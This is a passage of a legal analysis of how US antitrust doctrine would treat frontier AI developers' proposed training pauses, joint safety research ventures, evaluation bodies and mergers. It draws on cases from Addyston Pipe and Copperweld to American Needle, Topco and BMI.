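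The merged training venture fits this class well. A member that continued its own large training runs would compete with a company it partly owned, and might keep its best researchers for itself. But Taft also described cases in which a partnership was part of a plan to bring a whole industry under one management. In those cases, he wrote, the restraint became the main purpose and the partnership was merely ancillary to it. Courts required proof of an actual intent to monopolise, which evidence of the members' worries about safety might help to rebut. A plaintiff would still ask why the venture needed all four developers, when together they account for 90% of sales.

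The analogy is much weaker for the research venture. A partner's promise not to compete protects the firm's business, but this venture's business is safety research. A member that trains a new frontier model competes with the other members in selling models, not with the venture's research, and the cap protects the members from that competition.

The members could reply that a developer in the middle of a large run might withdraw its 50 researchers or the computing power it had promised. That danger would justify a firm commitment to supply both, but a cap on training goes further than is needed to protect the venture. They could also compare the cap to the employee's promise, which protects confidential knowledge. Joint research might reveal ways to make models more capable, and one member could use them to overtake the rest. Taft allowed restraints against "an unjust use" of what a contract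 produces, so his rule might support a limit on using the shared results in training. It would not easily support a ban on every run above 10²⁷ operations, including runs that did not use those results.

The evaluation body resembles a partnership even less. Its members share access to their models but don't run a business together, and the body can finish a test whether or not the developer then stops training. If the members argued that testing is meant to stop dangerous training, they would come close to conceding that the stop-on-fail rule is the contract's main purpose, when they need it to be ancillary to something else.

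Taft's account of the void agreements also suggests examining why each member of a venture accepts a restraint. In those cases, each company had promised to restrain itself only because the others made the same promise. A developer that offers to pause if its rivals do is proposing the same exchange. Adding joint research to the agreement helps justify it only if the members accept the cap for the sake of the research rather than because the others accept it.

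### Ruinous competition and a dangerous race

The argument for an agreed pause has the same structure as the pipe makers' defence. In both, each company feels forced to compete in a way that leaves all of them worse off, and only an agreement can stop it. Taft's objection also seems to apply to both. A judge who accepted that the race was dangerous would still have to decide how much to slow it, and would find Amodei's "extra year or two" no easier to assess than a reasonable price for pipe.

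The best reason to treat an AI pause differently from the pipe makers' agreement is that the harm each aims to prevent falls on different people. The pipe makers wanted protection from price competition that hurt them but benefited the cities that bought their pipe. The harm that worries AI developers would fall largely on people who neither make nor buy frontier models. The common law has shown some concern for such people. Taft quoted an English judge, Baron Parke, who wrote that courts enforce limited restraints "for the benefit of the public at large".

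A safety test might also provide a measure of how much restraint is necessary, which the pipe makers lacked. Taft did not trust judges to decide how much competition was desirable "on principles of political economy". Experts can produce evidence on the more technical question of whether a model can help an amateur make a biological weapon. Under a stop-on-fail rule, the answer determines when training stops and resumes. The research venture's cap has no such basis, because it expires after twelve months whatever the researchers have found.

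The developers could also point out that the pipe makers faked bids to deceive their customers, whereas a venture could publish its training limit. The American Antitrust Institute (2026), a non-profit that promotes competition, argues that well-advised wrongdoers would choose a secret agreement over a public contract. But it also warns that some collaborations are a cover for naked price fixing, so openness alone would not prove that a venture was genuine.

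These are good reasons to take the developers' motives more seriously than the pipe makers', but they do not make the cap ancillary. Taft's rule did not depend on how strong the pipe makers' reason was, since he condemned their agreement even assuming that competition would destroy them. The developers would also benefit commercially from a pause, whatever their motives. Proof that the race is dangerous could persuade Congress to pass a law, and it might count under the rule of reason if courts accept safety as a justification. But to avoid the per se rule under Taft's approach, the developers would need to show that the venture's own work requires the cap.

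## Whether the companies still count as separate under the single-entity rule

If the law treats the members of a venture as one company, they have made no agreement that Section 1 covers, and a court never has to decide whether their training limit is naked or ancillary. In *American Needle, Inc. v. National Football League* (2010), Justice John Paul Stevens called this question "different from and antecedent to" the question of whether an arrangement is unreasonable. Four developers would therefore like to be treated as one company, and might hope that forming a jointly owned company would be enough.

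### Copperweld and the wholly owned subsidiary

The modern rule comes from *Copperweld Corp. v. Independence Tube Corp.* (1984), a dispute over steel tubing. In 1972, Copperweld bought the Regal tubing business from Lear Siegler, a conglomerate that had run it as an internal division, and moved it into a new wholly owned subsidiary. Lear Siegler promised not to compete with Regal for five years, the kind of promise in the first of Taft's five classes.

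David Grohne, who had run Regal before the sale, then set up a rival, Independence Tube. Copperweld's lawyer advised that the promise did not bind Grohne personally. Copperweld nonetheless sent a warning letter to the Yoder Company, which had just agreed to supply Grohne with a tubing mill. Yoder backed out two days later, and Independence started production nine months late.

A jury found that Copperweld and its subsidiary Regal had conspired to restrain trade, but that Yoder had not joined them. It awarded about $2.5 million, which the court trebled to $7.5 million. The Seventh Circuit upheld the verdict because it saw enough evidence that the parent and subsidiary were separate. The trial judge had told the jury to consider, among other things, whether they had different managers, clients, offices and bank accounts.

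The Supreme Court reversed by five votes to three. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that a parent and a wholly owned subsidiary have "a complete unity of interest". The subsidiary acts for its only shareholder, and the parent can take full control at any time, so separate offices and bank accounts only show how the parent has chosen to organise itself. Burger compared the two companies to a team of horses with a single driver. Regal had been a division for four years before it became a subsidiary, and he found no meaningful difference in how it operated before and after the change. If the legal form mattered, companies would turn their subsidiaries into divisions, as the distiller Seagram had done after losing a similar case in 1951.

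Burger admitted that his rule left a gap, because one large company can restrain trade as much as two conspirators can. He thought Congress had left the gap on purpose, so that companies would not have to justify every aggressive decision in court. An agreement between separate companies is more suspicious, since it removes some of the "independent centers of decisionmaking that competition assumes and demands". Stevens argued in dissent that courts could already approve harmless agreements within a corporate family under the rule of reason, and that Copperweld's conduct was not harmless, because it had delayed a new competitor.

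The decision covers only wholly owned subsidiaries. Burger declined to consider when a parent might conspire with a company it owned in part, and lower courts have since disagreed about how much ownership is enough. He did discuss *Timken Roller Bearing Co. v. United States* (1951), in which an American manufacturer made restrictive agreements with two foreign companies in which it held stakes of 30% and 50%. Burger observed that the manufacturer controlled neither, which suggests that he would not have treated the three as one company.

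He also preserved an older rule from *United States v. Yellow Cab Co.* (1947), which he read to mean that common ownership is no defence if restraining trade was "the primary object of the combination". Under that rule, developers that merged mainly to stop competing could not use the merger to show that they were one company.

### American Needle and the jointly owned company

Twenty-six years later, Stevens wrote for a unanimous Court in *American Needle*, which concerned a venture much more like the ones AI developers might form. The 32 teams of the National Football League (NFL) licensed their names and logos through a jointly owned company, NFL Properties. For many years it had let several manufacturers, including American Needle, make hats with team logos. In 2001, after the teams ratified the change, it gave one manufacturer an exclusive headwear licence, according to the U.S. Department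 of Justice's brief in *American Needle, Inc. v. NFL*. Reebok received the licence for ten years, according to Mondaq's *Supreme Court Holds Collective Licensing of NFL Teams Intellectual Property Subject to* (2010). American Needle sued, and the Seventh Circuit ruled that the league and its teams were a single entity when they licensed their logos.

The Supreme Court disagreed. *The Impact of American Needle on IP and Contracts* (Kasdan, 2010) quotes the central passage, in which Stevens treated corporate form as inconclusive. Two legally distinct companies may still be one actor, as in *Copperweld*, but companies do not become one actor by organising themselves "under a single umbrella or into a structured joint venture". Courts apply a functional test, looking at who would otherwise have made the decision and asking whether the agreement joins "separate economic actors pursuing separate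 economic interests" (quoted in Jones Day, *Supreme Court Limits Antitrust Immunity for Joint Conduct in Action Against NFL*, 2010).

The NFL teams were separate actors. Each had its own owners and managers, and they competed for fans, ticket sales and players. They could also compete to license their trademarks. Justice Stevens wrote that, to a company that made hats, the New Orleans Saints and the Indianapolis Colts were "two potentially competing suppliers of valuable trademarks" (quoted in Constantine Cannon's *American Needle Scores Touchdown Against NFL In Supreme Court*).

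NFL Properties was a harder case, because it was a single corporation with its own management. Stevens held that its licensing decisions were still joint decisions of the teams, because the teams owned the logos and each had an interest in its own brand as well as in the company's profits. He added that if sharing profits were enough for immunity, any cartel could escape Section 1 by making a jointly owned company the exclusive seller of its members' products.

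The Court left open whether the exclusive licence was legal and sent the case back for a decision under the rule of reason. Stevens wrote that "football teams that need to cooperate are not trapped by antitrust law" (quoted in JURIST, 2010). Developers that fail to prove they are a single entity can likewise defend their venture, but they have to justify what it does.

### Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI

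If Google's management ordered Google DeepMind to stop training for six months, the order would be unilateral. Google DeepMind has its own chief executive and public identity, but Google can overrule it at any time, so the two are in the same position as Copperweld and Regal. The single-entity rule covers only what happens inside Google. If Google gave the order because it had promised Anthropic a pause, that promise would be an agreement between separate companies.

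Microsoft, by contrast, held 24% of OpenAI in September 2026, according to Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026). Its stake had been about 27% after OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025 and 25% in June 2026. Microsoft does not control OpenAI. The company's non-profit foundation kept control when the restructuring took effect, Fortune (2025) reported. In its accounts for the quarter before the restructuring, Microsoft used the equity method, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft obscures OpenAI's $11.5 billion loss last quarter* (2025). Accountants generally use that method when an investor has significant influence over a company but not control.

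The two companies depend on each other more than the shareholding suggests. Microsoft earned $10 billion from its commercial agreements with OpenAI in the quarter to 30 September 2026, almost 11% of its revenue. But a supplier and its customer do not have a complete unity of interest. If OpenAI pays Microsoft an extra dollar for cloud computing, Microsoft gains the dollar and loses only about 24 cents through its OpenAI shares, while OpenAI's other owners bear the rest. Infobae also describes them as partners that compete. An agreement between them to limit training would be an agreement between separate companies under Section 1.

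The same reasoning applies to Google's and Amazon's minority stakes in Anthropic. Such stakes could make a developer's legal position worse, because they are too small to bring immunity under *Copperweld* but can still be challenged under merger law. In *United States v. E. I. du Pont de Nemours & Co.* (1957), the Supreme Court held that du Pont's 23% stake in General Motors was unlawful because it threatened to shut other suppliers of car finishes and fabrics out of General Motors' business. Whether another stake of that size would be unlawful depends on its effects on the market.

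### The research venture and the evaluation body

The members of the venture would pool resources for research but remain separate companies. Each would have its own shareholders, sell its own models and, without the cap, decide when to start its next large run. The cap would replace the four companies' separate decisions with one. In the language of *American Needle*, it would join independent centres of decision-making on the subject where their independence matters most to customers.

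The members of the evaluation body have an even weaker claim to be a single entity, because the body has to be independent of the developers it tests, whereas the teams owned NFL Properties. Under both the individual and the collective stop-on-fail rules, the body can stop a training run only because the developers agreed to obey it. This weakens an argument the members might make, that a pause after a failed test is one organisation's decision because the body alone decides which models pass.

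Burger King faced a similar claim in *Arrington v. Burger King Worldwide, Inc.* (2022), which vLex's *Joint Ventures* summarises. Restaurant workers sued over a no-hire agreement in the company's contracts with its franchisees. A district court dismissed the case because it considered the company and its franchisees a single enterprise. The Eleventh Circuit reversed, finding that the workers had plausibly alleged concerted action because each franchisee pursued its own economic interests when it hired staff. The franchisees traded under one brand and had signed the same restriction, so they had more in common than four developers that sell rival models under different names.

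### The merged training venture

The members of the merged training venture have the best argument for being treated as a single entity, at least in part. One company would own the computing power and employ the researchers for every run above 10²⁷ operations. When its managers choose which experiment to try first, or its engineers restart a failed run, nobody outside the company has another plan for those chips, so a court could treat many such decisions as internal.

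The members promise not to train above the threshold outside the jointly owned company. Because each could otherwise start such runs with its own money, the promise is an agreement between separate companies, even if they write it into that company's founding documents.

The company's decision to schedule six runs instead of ten is harder to classify, because the members still compete in selling their existing models. Suppose the members have 35%, 30%, 20% and 5% of all sales. The largest has the most to lose when a better model makes its current one obsolete, so it may prefer fewer runs. The smallest has few sales to protect and may want a new model quickly. If the directors appointed by the largest member voted for six runs to protect its existing sales, they would be pursuing an interest that the company does not have. Stevens made a similar point about the teams, which had their own interests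 when they voted on what NFL Properties should do.

The federal government had proposed a more precise test in *American Needle*. According to the law firm Pillsbury, Elena Kagan, then the solicitor general, argued in a brief that companies are legally incapable of conspiring about a part of their business that they have "effectively merged". The merger would have to end actual and potential competition between them in that part, and the restraint would have to have no significant effect on competition outside it.

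The schedule would probably fail Kagan's test. The members have merged their largest training runs, but training fewer models affects their competition in sales, which they have not merged. Potential competition in training might also survive, since members can still train models just below the threshold and keep the staff to do so. The Court, however, found it unnecessary to adopt the test. Pillsbury concludes that some actions of a joint venture may be unilateral, but that the scope of this protection is unclear and may be narrow.

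The members could improve their position by giving the company independent directors and paying its managers according to the company's own results. It would then be more credible that the company chose six runs for its own reasons, such as a shortage of chips or the time needed to test each model. But these changes would also weaken the members' control over the pace of training, and they may have formed the company to get that control. Even if a court counts the schedule as an agreement, *Texaco Inc. v. Dagher* (2006) may still protect it from the per se rule as part of the venture's core activity.

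### The price of full integration

The four developers could remove the doubt by merging completely, including their sales operations. Their shareholders would then own one company, and its decision to pause would be as unilateral as one made by Google. But the merger would be an agreement. Burger wrote in *Copperweld* that a company's first acquisition of control "will always be subject to scrutiny" under Section 1 of the Sherman Act and Section 7 of the Clayton Act. Section 7 prohibits acquisitions of shares or assets that may substantially lessen competition.

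Section 7 can apply even without a full merger. In *United States v. Penn-Olin Chemical Co.* (1964), the Supreme Court held that it applied to a jointly owned company that two chemical companies had formed to make sodium chlorate. The merged training venture could therefore face both a conspiracy claim over its training limits and a merger claim over its formation.

Merger cases usually begin with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, a measure of market concentration calculated by adding the squares of every seller's market share. The index approaches zero in a market of many tiny sellers and is 10,000 in a monopoly. The calculation below uses the shares stipulated above.

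| Seller | Share of sales | Share squared |
|---|---|---|
| Largest developer | 35% | 1,225 |
| Next largest | 30% | 900 |
| Third largest | 20% | 400 |
| Smallest of the four | 5% | 25 |
| **The four as separate companies** | **90%** | **2,550** |
| **The four as one company** | **90%** | **8,100** |

The developers outside the merger have the other 10% of sales. They add at most 100 points to either total if they are a single company, and almost nothing if they are many small ones. The merger raises the index by 5,550 points, from about 2,550 to about 8,100.

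The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission kept their 2023 Merger Guidelines in force after the change of administration in 2025. Under these guidelines, they presume that a merger is harmful if it raises the index by more than 100 points and either leaves it above 1,800 or gives the merged company a share above 30%. The increase from merging the four developers would be more than 50 times the 100-point threshold. The merger would also have been presumed harmful under the looser 2010 guidelines, which required an increase of more than 200 points and a final score above 2,500.

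The 2023 presumption would still apply to a smaller merger. If only the developers with 20% and 5% combined, the index would rise by 200 points, to about 2,750. The market is already so concentrated that a merger of any two of the four developers would exceed the threshold.

These figures treat the four as one seller, so they fit a full merger better than the merged training venture, whose members keep their existing models and customers. The difference would shrink as those models became obsolete and frontier customers increasingly depended on the jointly owned company's models.

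The presumption is less harsh than the per se rule because the developers could try to rebut it, for instance with evidence that new competitors would soon enter the market, and a court would have to consider that evidence. Such evidence would be hard to find, since only 10% of sales are outside the group and training a frontier model requires very large sums. The agencies could also sue to block the merger before it took effect, so the developers might spend a year in litigation while their separate training runs continued.

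If the merger survived, the new company could pause with little risk of breaking Section 1. Section 2 of the Sherman Act, which prohibits monopolisation, would still apply to a company with 90% of sales and would limit how it treated its remaining rivals. But a monopolist does not break Section 2 merely by producing less. Customers would permanently lose the competition among the four on price, quality and safety, which is a greater loss than they would suffer under a temporary pause.

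If the developers' documents showed that they had merged to slow training, a plaintiff could also cite the *Yellow Cab* rule and argue that the restraint was the primary object of the combination. The developers would then need to show that the merged company had a productive purpose of its own, such as training models that none of them could have trained alone.

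## How courts tell a real venture from a sham

If a court treats the members of a venture as separate companies, it must then decide whether their collaboration is real. A sham venture exists only in form, to cover a naked restraint. The ancillary restraints doctrine does not protect its members, so they usually face the per se rule. Members of a legitimate joint venture avoid the per se rule at this stage, but they still have to justify each training limit.

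### What makes a venture legitimate

No statute defines a legitimate joint venture, so courts look at what the members have combined and what financial risk they share. In *Arizona v. Maricopa County Medical Society* (1982), doctors had used non-profit foundations to agree on the maximum fees they would charge insured patients. The Supreme Court held the agreement per se illegal. It contrasted the doctors, who still ran competing practices, with partners who pool their capital and share losses as well as profits.

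A venture also looks more genuine if it produces something its members could not have made alone. The research venture does well on all these points. Its members contribute 200 researchers and $1 billion of computing power, they all lose money if the research fails, and they may learn things that no single developer would have paid to study. The evaluation body pools less. Its members grant access to their models and get comparable test results in return, which is a real service, but they invest little together. Under the collective stop-on-fail rule, they do share the consequences of a failed test, since all four stop training, but those consequences come from the restraint rather than from a joint investment.

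A court can also ask what the members would still do together without the restraint. The pipe makers in *Addyston Pipe* would have had nothing left to do together, whereas the research venture would still have a laboratory. If the venture's members say the research would continue, they show that the venture is real but suggest that it does not need the cap. If they say the venture would collapse, the court will want to know why. A shortage of computing power for the research would be a reasonable explanation, but the members would damage their case if they would leave merely because their rivals were free to train again.

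### Timing, purpose and money in three Supreme Court cases

If companies agreed to limit competition before they formed a venture, the venture may be an afterthought. In *Timken* (1951), an American bearing manufacturer claimed that its agreements with British Timken and French Timken were ancillary to a joint venture. The manufacturer and an English businessman named Dewar had bought British Timken in 1927 and set up French Timken in 1928. But the American company and British Timken's predecessor had divided the world's markets between them as early as 1909, eighteen years before the venture began. Justice Hugo Black wrote for the U.S. Supreme Court that companies could not justify suppressing competition by "labeling the project a 'joint venture'", since perhaps every such agreement could carry that label.

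The manufacturer also argued that it was only protecting its trademark. Black answered that the agreements covered bearings whether or not they carried the Timken name. He added that the restraints would have been unlawful even if they had been incidental to a real venture, though a modern court would be less likely to hold this without qualification. The manufacturer had to give up the restraints, but a majority of the justices let it keep its foreign shares.

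The venture in *Citizen Publishing Co. v. United States* (1969) was much more substantial. In 1940, Tucson's two daily newspapers, the profitable *Star* and the loss-making *Citizen*, transferred their printing and distribution equipment to a company they owned equally. They kept separate newsrooms. The company did print and deliver both papers, but it also sold all their advertising at jointly set rates and divided the profits by a fixed ratio. The owners promised not to start any competing business in the county.

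The telling fact was the agreement's purpose, which the Supreme Court described as "to end any business or commercial competition between the two papers". The owners said that the *Citizen* would have failed without the agreement, but they had never tried to sell it, and one of them had been prepared to cover its losses for a while. The papers' combined pre-tax profits rose from $27,531 in 1940 to $1,727,217 in 1964, though Tucson also grew in those years. The Court upheld an order that ended the joint pricing, the profit pool and the promise not to compete, but did not prohibit all joint operations. In 1970 Congress passed the Newspaper Preservation Act to protect some arrangements of this kind.

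Justice John Harlan agreed with the result for a different reason. The agreement would have expired in 1965, but in 1953 the owners extended it to 1990. Both papers had been profitable for years by 1953, so Harlan thought the owners needed to justify the renewal itself. Members of a venture that renews a twelve-month training cap could also have to justify the renewal, because whatever excused the cap in the first year might no longer be true.

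In *Palmer v. BRG of Georgia, Inc.* (1990), a price increase revealed that a licensing arrangement was a sham. BRG and Harcourt Brace Jovanovich (HBJ) had competed hard to sell courses for Georgia's bar examination. In 1980, HBJ gave BRG an exclusive licence to use its materials and brand name in Georgia and promised to stay out of the state. BRG promised not to compete with HBJ elsewhere, which had no obvious connection with a licence for Georgia. The price of BRG's course immediately rose from $150 to over $400.

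HBJ received $100 for each student and 40% of revenue over $350. If the formula applied to each student's fee, HBJ received $120 from a $400 course and BRG kept $280, almost twice what BRG had charged while the companies competed. The Supreme Court held the agreement "unlawful on its face" without hearing oral argument. BRG had received a real licence to teaching materials, but that did not explain why the companies needed to stop competing.

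### Topco, a real collaboration condemned anyway

The members of Topco, a buying cooperative, had a much better case than any of these companies but still lost. About 25 small and medium-sized supermarket chains had set up the cooperative to obtain good products under their own brands, as the large national chains did. In *United States v. Topco Associates, Inc.* (1972), the government challenged the rules that gave each member a territory where, in practice, no other member could sell Topco-brand goods. A trial judge had found that the rules helped members compete with larger chains and that this benefit far outweighed any harm.

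Justice Thurgood Marshall held that the judge should not have weighed the benefits, because competitors had divided territories and the per se rule applied. Good intentions could not justify a naked restraint. Marshall wrote that only Congress could choose to give up competition in one part of the economy for more competition in another. His reasoning would make it hard for developers to persuade a court to accept less competition in AI in exchange for safety.

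Chief Justice Warren Burger argued in dissent that the territories were ancillary. Topco products did not exist until the chains created them together, and the trial judge had found that a chain needed annual sales of at least $250 million to run a competitive private-label programme alone. The members' sales totalled $2.3 billion, or about $92 million each on average. Justice Harry Blackmun agreed with Burger that the decision would help the largest chains grow larger, but he thought the per se rule was too firmly established to resist.

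Marshall found a weakness in the members' argument. They claimed that the cooperative could not exist without exclusive territories, but also that the territories had never stopped a member from building a store. Developers would have the same problem if they told a court that a training cap was vital to their research, then said that it hardly slowed anyone down when the plaintiff tried to prove harm.

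Later critics have mostly sided with Burger. According to *Rambling Through Economic Theory*, even Howard Shapiro, who argued the case for the government, privately doubted its position. In *Rothery Storage & Van Co. v. Atlas Van Lines, Inc.* (1986), Judge Robert Bork wrote that the Supreme Court had effectively overruled *Topco* insofar as it made every restraint between competitors illegal per se. But the Supreme Court then relied on *Topco* in *Palmer*, so a plaintiff can still cite it. Most courts would now ask first whether the restraint was ancillary to the collaboration. Even so, much of the sympathy for Topco comes from its small size. Its members averaged 6% of sales in their areas and faced bigger rivals, while the four developers together have 90% of frontier model sales.

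### The car makers and the smog devices

The closest precedent for an agreed training pause may be *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n* (1970), which never went to trial. In 1969, the federal government sued the association, General Motors, Ford, Chrysler and American Motors over their joint programme to reduce air pollution from cars. It charged that they had conspired to eliminate competition in developing, making and installing pollution controls, and in buying other inventors' patents.

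The programme was based on a cross-licence of 1 July 1955, under which the makers shared their patents on pollution devices. Sharing patents can spread a good invention quickly, but it also weakens the incentive to invent. If Ford could use any device that General Motors patented, General Motors would gain no lead by inventing one first, and Ford would lose little by waiting. According to Time's *Autos*, the government also accused the makers of using the agreement to limit what they paid outside companies for patents. Chrysler replied that the charges would "inevitably inhibit" joint work on pollution.

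The government alleged that the makers had also agreed on when to install pollution controls. One agreement concerned a device that sends fumes from the crankcase, the lower part of the engine, back into the cylinders to burn. The government said the makers could have fitted it nationwide on their 1962 models but agreed in 1961 to wait for the 1963 models. Commercial Motor's *U.S. Anti-pollution Drive*, which reported the association's decision, put the price of one unit between £1 10s and £2 5s, or about $4 to $6. Cars sold in California had carried such devices for over a year.

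An earlier Time news report made the same decision look generous. Abraham Ribicoff, the secretary of health, education and welfare, had threatened to seek legislation unless the makers fitted the devices to their 1964 models. The common date beat his deadline by a year, though if the government was right, the makers could have acted even sooner. Ate Up With Motor's *Science, Skullduggery, and Bad Faith*, a motoring history, argues that the makers adopted the device to derail California's standards for exhaust fumes.

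The government also alleged that in 1964 the carmakers agreed to tell California that they could not fit exhaust controls before the 1967 models. After the state approved devices from outside companies, the carmakers found that they could fit their own to the 1966 models. This is the most damaging part of the story because the outsiders' success suggested that the carmakers' technical excuse was false.

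The joint research was real. A list attached to the court's *Modified Final Judgment* (1982) names dozens of technical reports from 1967 and 1968, including General Motors' work on a charcoal canister for petrol vapour and Ford's on a ceramic exhaust reactor. A plaintiff can therefore allege that competitors used a research programme to delay a technology without alleging that they did no research.

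### What the consent decree can and cannot prove

A grand jury investigated the car makers for eighteen months and returned no indictment. The government then brought its civil suit, and after eight months of negotiation the parties settled it with a consent decree, a court order whose terms both sides accept. Judge Jesse Curtis approved it in October 1969. The decree prohibited the makers from sharing confidential information about their emission controls and from conspiring to present a united front to regulators, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *United States v. Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of the United States* (1981).

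The 1982 version, which replaced the original terms, prohibited agreements to delay installing the devices or to "restrain individual decisions as to installation dates", but expressly allowed otherwise lawful joint research. That distinction would be useful to a lawyer advising AI developers. The 1982 version also required the makers to license the patents covered by the 1955 agreement to anyone, free of royalties.

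States, counties and cities had tried to stop the settlement in 1969 because they wanted a trial or an admission of liability that they could use in their own claims for treble damages. Under the Clayton Act, a judgment that the government wins at trial can serve as initial proof in private suits, but a consent decree entered before any testimony cannot. The makers would not settle on the objectors' terms. Curtis refused to let the objectors join the case, but he arranged for private plaintiffs to seek the grand jury's evidence by subpoena if they showed good cause.

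The private suits did not settle the facts either. In a 1973 ruling, *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution*, the court noted that the plaintiffs relied on the cross-licence and "somewhat undefined" acts of delay and conceded that proof of any specific delay was not at issue. Environmental Law Reporter's *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution* (1976) records the dismissal of suits by 22 states and other plaintiffs over the alleged 16-year conspiracy.

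The decree therefore shows only that the government was willing to treat a joint safety programme as a cover for delay, and that the car makers preferred accepting restrictions to fighting the case. It does not prove that they conspired or that cars would have been cleaner without the programme. AI developers could fairly reply that a training pause would hold back a dangerous technology, whereas the car makers allegedly held back a safety technology. That difference matters more to whether a pause is a good idea than to whether the venture is a sham, because in both cases competitors would have replaced their separate decisions about timing with a joint one.

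### Warning signs in the research venture and the evaluation body

These cases suggest five warning signs. The first row of the table also requires the assumption that each of the ten suspended runs would have cost $2 billion.

| Warning sign | Research venture | Evaluation body |
|---|---|---|
| A trivial budget beside the value of the suspended training | $1 billion of computing power for research, against $20 billion of suspended runs | Less revealing, because a test normally costs far less than a training run |
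| A limit agreed before the research plan | Serious if the members settled the cap first and chose the research later | Serious if the members agreed to stop first and chose the tests later |
| A limit that outlasts the project | Low at first, since both last twelve months; higher if the research ends early or the members renew the cap | Higher, since a halt has no end date and stricter thresholds could prolong it |
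| Members who control the tests | Does not apply directly, since the cap does not depend on a test | Low if the body sets its own thresholds; high if the members set them |
| Growth beyond the stated purpose | Researchers start to exchange product plans or release dates | The body starts to recommend release dates or the size of training runs |

The budget is the research venture's most visible problem. Its members would spend $1 billion on computing power for research and avoid $20 billion in training costs, though they would probably spend some of the savings on smaller runs. A plaintiff could argue that they had bought a pause for 5% of what it saved them. No court has set a minimum ratio of spending to savings, and good research can be cheap. The members would do better to show that the research needed $1 billion than to add money just to raise the ratio.

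If a venture were formed after the summer of 2026, a plaintiff could argue that it grew out of the executives' calls for a slowdown. The members could point to earlier work on safety, including the tests that Anthropic and OpenAI ran on each other's models in 2025 and the Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement. That history would help show that safety work was not an afterthought, but it would not help much in defending the cap, which was not part of the earlier work.

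The main concern with the evaluation body is who controls the tests. *The "Safety" Cartel*, on the blog aicentral, points out that a company that helps set a safety threshold can influence when a rival's model passes it. Suppose the developer with 35% of sales has a new model ready and its smallest rival is about to train a better one. If the large developer could choose the tests, it might favour those its own model had already passed. Independent control of the thresholds would largely remove this danger, but the members could still agree in advance on what happens after a failure.

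Rishi Satia, an antitrust lawyer at Morgan Lewis, warns in PYMNTS's *Regulators Target the Fine Print Behind AI Power Plays* about restraints that were defensible when a venture began but "became stale over time". He advises companies to define a collaboration's purpose at the start, connect each restraint to it and review the restraints regularly. Records of these steps are useful only if they match what the members do. The American Antitrust Institute argues that courts should often apply the per se rule or a quick look to collaborations with pretextual justifications. The parties may also dispute who has to prove the pretext.

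The research venture is easier to defend as a real collaboration because its members pool so much. The evaluation body's members pool less, but its training limit is more closely connected to its work.

### How the developers describe the slowdown

Plaintiffs also look for evidence of purpose in companies' statements, and the developers made many in 2026. John Bergmayer, a lawyer at the advocacy group Public Knowledge, thinks their choice of words has left them in a difficult position, the French technology site Clubic reports. Competition economists look first at whether an agreement reduces output and only then at its stated aim. Bergmayer suggests that the developers could have emphasised joint safety protocols instead and presented slower releases only as a consequence.

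This advice is good only if the developers change what they do. If they keep the same cap and call it a protocol, they are relabelling a restraint, and *Timken* shows that a new label does little to make a restraint lawful. If they instead agree on a test first, and each company delays a run because it has not finished testing, the delay has a cause other than the rivals' promise to delay as well. The developers' records would show that cause.

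David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, called Anthropic and OpenAI a duopoly and their request for an antitrust waiver a pretext for building a cartel, according to Clubic. His opinion is not a court ruling, and companies may generally ask the government for favourable laws even if those laws would reduce competition. A plaintiff could still argue that companies would not seek a waiver for conduct they believed lawful. The developers could answer that they asked because the law was uncertain.

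Roger Alford, a law professor and former senior official in the Justice Department's antitrust division, offers a less sinister explanation. He thinks the developers want a waiver because none of them wants to pause alone while its rivals keep training. They could have that motive and still sincerely fear AI, but an agreement based on it would be the kind of bare exchange of promises that Taft refused to enforce.

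David Lawrence, a former policy director of the same division, defends the developers more strongly. He argues that agreements to prevent a catastrophic risk increase output and promote competition, and that the ancillary restraints doctrine protects them. But a good reason for a restraint does not make it ancillary, so his argument would help the members of a real research venture or evaluation body more than companies that agreed only to pause.

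If the collaboration is real, the members' wish to slow AI development does not turn it into a sham. In *Chicago Board of Trade*, Justice Louis Brandeis wrote that intent, good or bad, does not by itself decide whether a restraint is lawful, but that knowing it "may help the court to interpret facts and to predict consequences". If a venture had 200 researchers producing results, an executive's email about wanting a pause would not make it a sham, but the email could help a judge decide why the contract contained a cap that the researchers had never requested.

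## Limits on the venture's own output, from BMI to Texaco v. Dagher

A joint venture that makes something has to decide how much to make and what to charge. If competitors own the venture, those decisions look like agreements between them on output and price. Courts would condemn such agreements per se if they covered the owners' separate products. The Supreme Court nonetheless lets a real venture run its own business, within limits it worked out in cases about music, college football and petrol.

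### BMI and the blanket licence

In *Broadcast Music, Inc. v. Columbia Broadcasting System, Inc.* (*BMI*, 1979), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a product that could not exist without a common price. The television network CBS had sued ASCAP and BMI, two organisations that license music for composers and publishers. Victor Herbert and a few other composers had founded ASCAP in 1914 because performances were too numerous and fleeting for a composer to license individually, or even detect. By the time of the lawsuit, ASCAP's catalogue held three million compositions and BMI's one million.

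Both organisations mainly sold blanket licences. A broadcaster paid a flat sum or a percentage of its revenue and could play anything in the catalogue as often as it liked for an agreed period. CBS argued that thousands of competing composers were selling through one agent at one price. The trial judge dismissed the case, but the Second Circuit held that the licence was price fixing and illegal per se.

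Justice Byron White, writing for the Supreme Court, reversed that decision. He pointed out that two partners who set the price of their services are literally "price fixing", but do not break the per se rule. He said a court should ask whether a practice would almost always restrict competition and reduce output. The blanket licence seemed to make more music available. Without it, a nightclub would have to find and bargain with the owner of every song it played, and each owner would have to check what every nightclub played. The licence gave immediate access to the whole catalogue, which no composer could sell alone. White called it "to some extent, a different product", with the individual songs as its raw material. Since a single licence needs a single price, the composers could not offer it without agreeing on one.

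The composers also remained free to license their own songs directly under a consent decree the government had obtained, and the trial judge had found that CBS could have bought music that way. White sent the case back for the lower court to consider the licence under the rule of reason, without holding that it was lawful. He admitted that a large network might need the licence less than a nightclub did.

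The evaluation body could use part of this argument. A report comparing all four developers' models on the same tests would be a new product that none of them could credibly produce alone, and somebody would have to set its price. But the report does not depend on the stop-on-fail rule, so *BMI* does not help justify that rule. *BMI* helps the research venture even less, because ASCAP's members kept the right to sell their songs separately, while the venture's members would give up the large training runs they had each planned.

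### The evidence that sank the football plan

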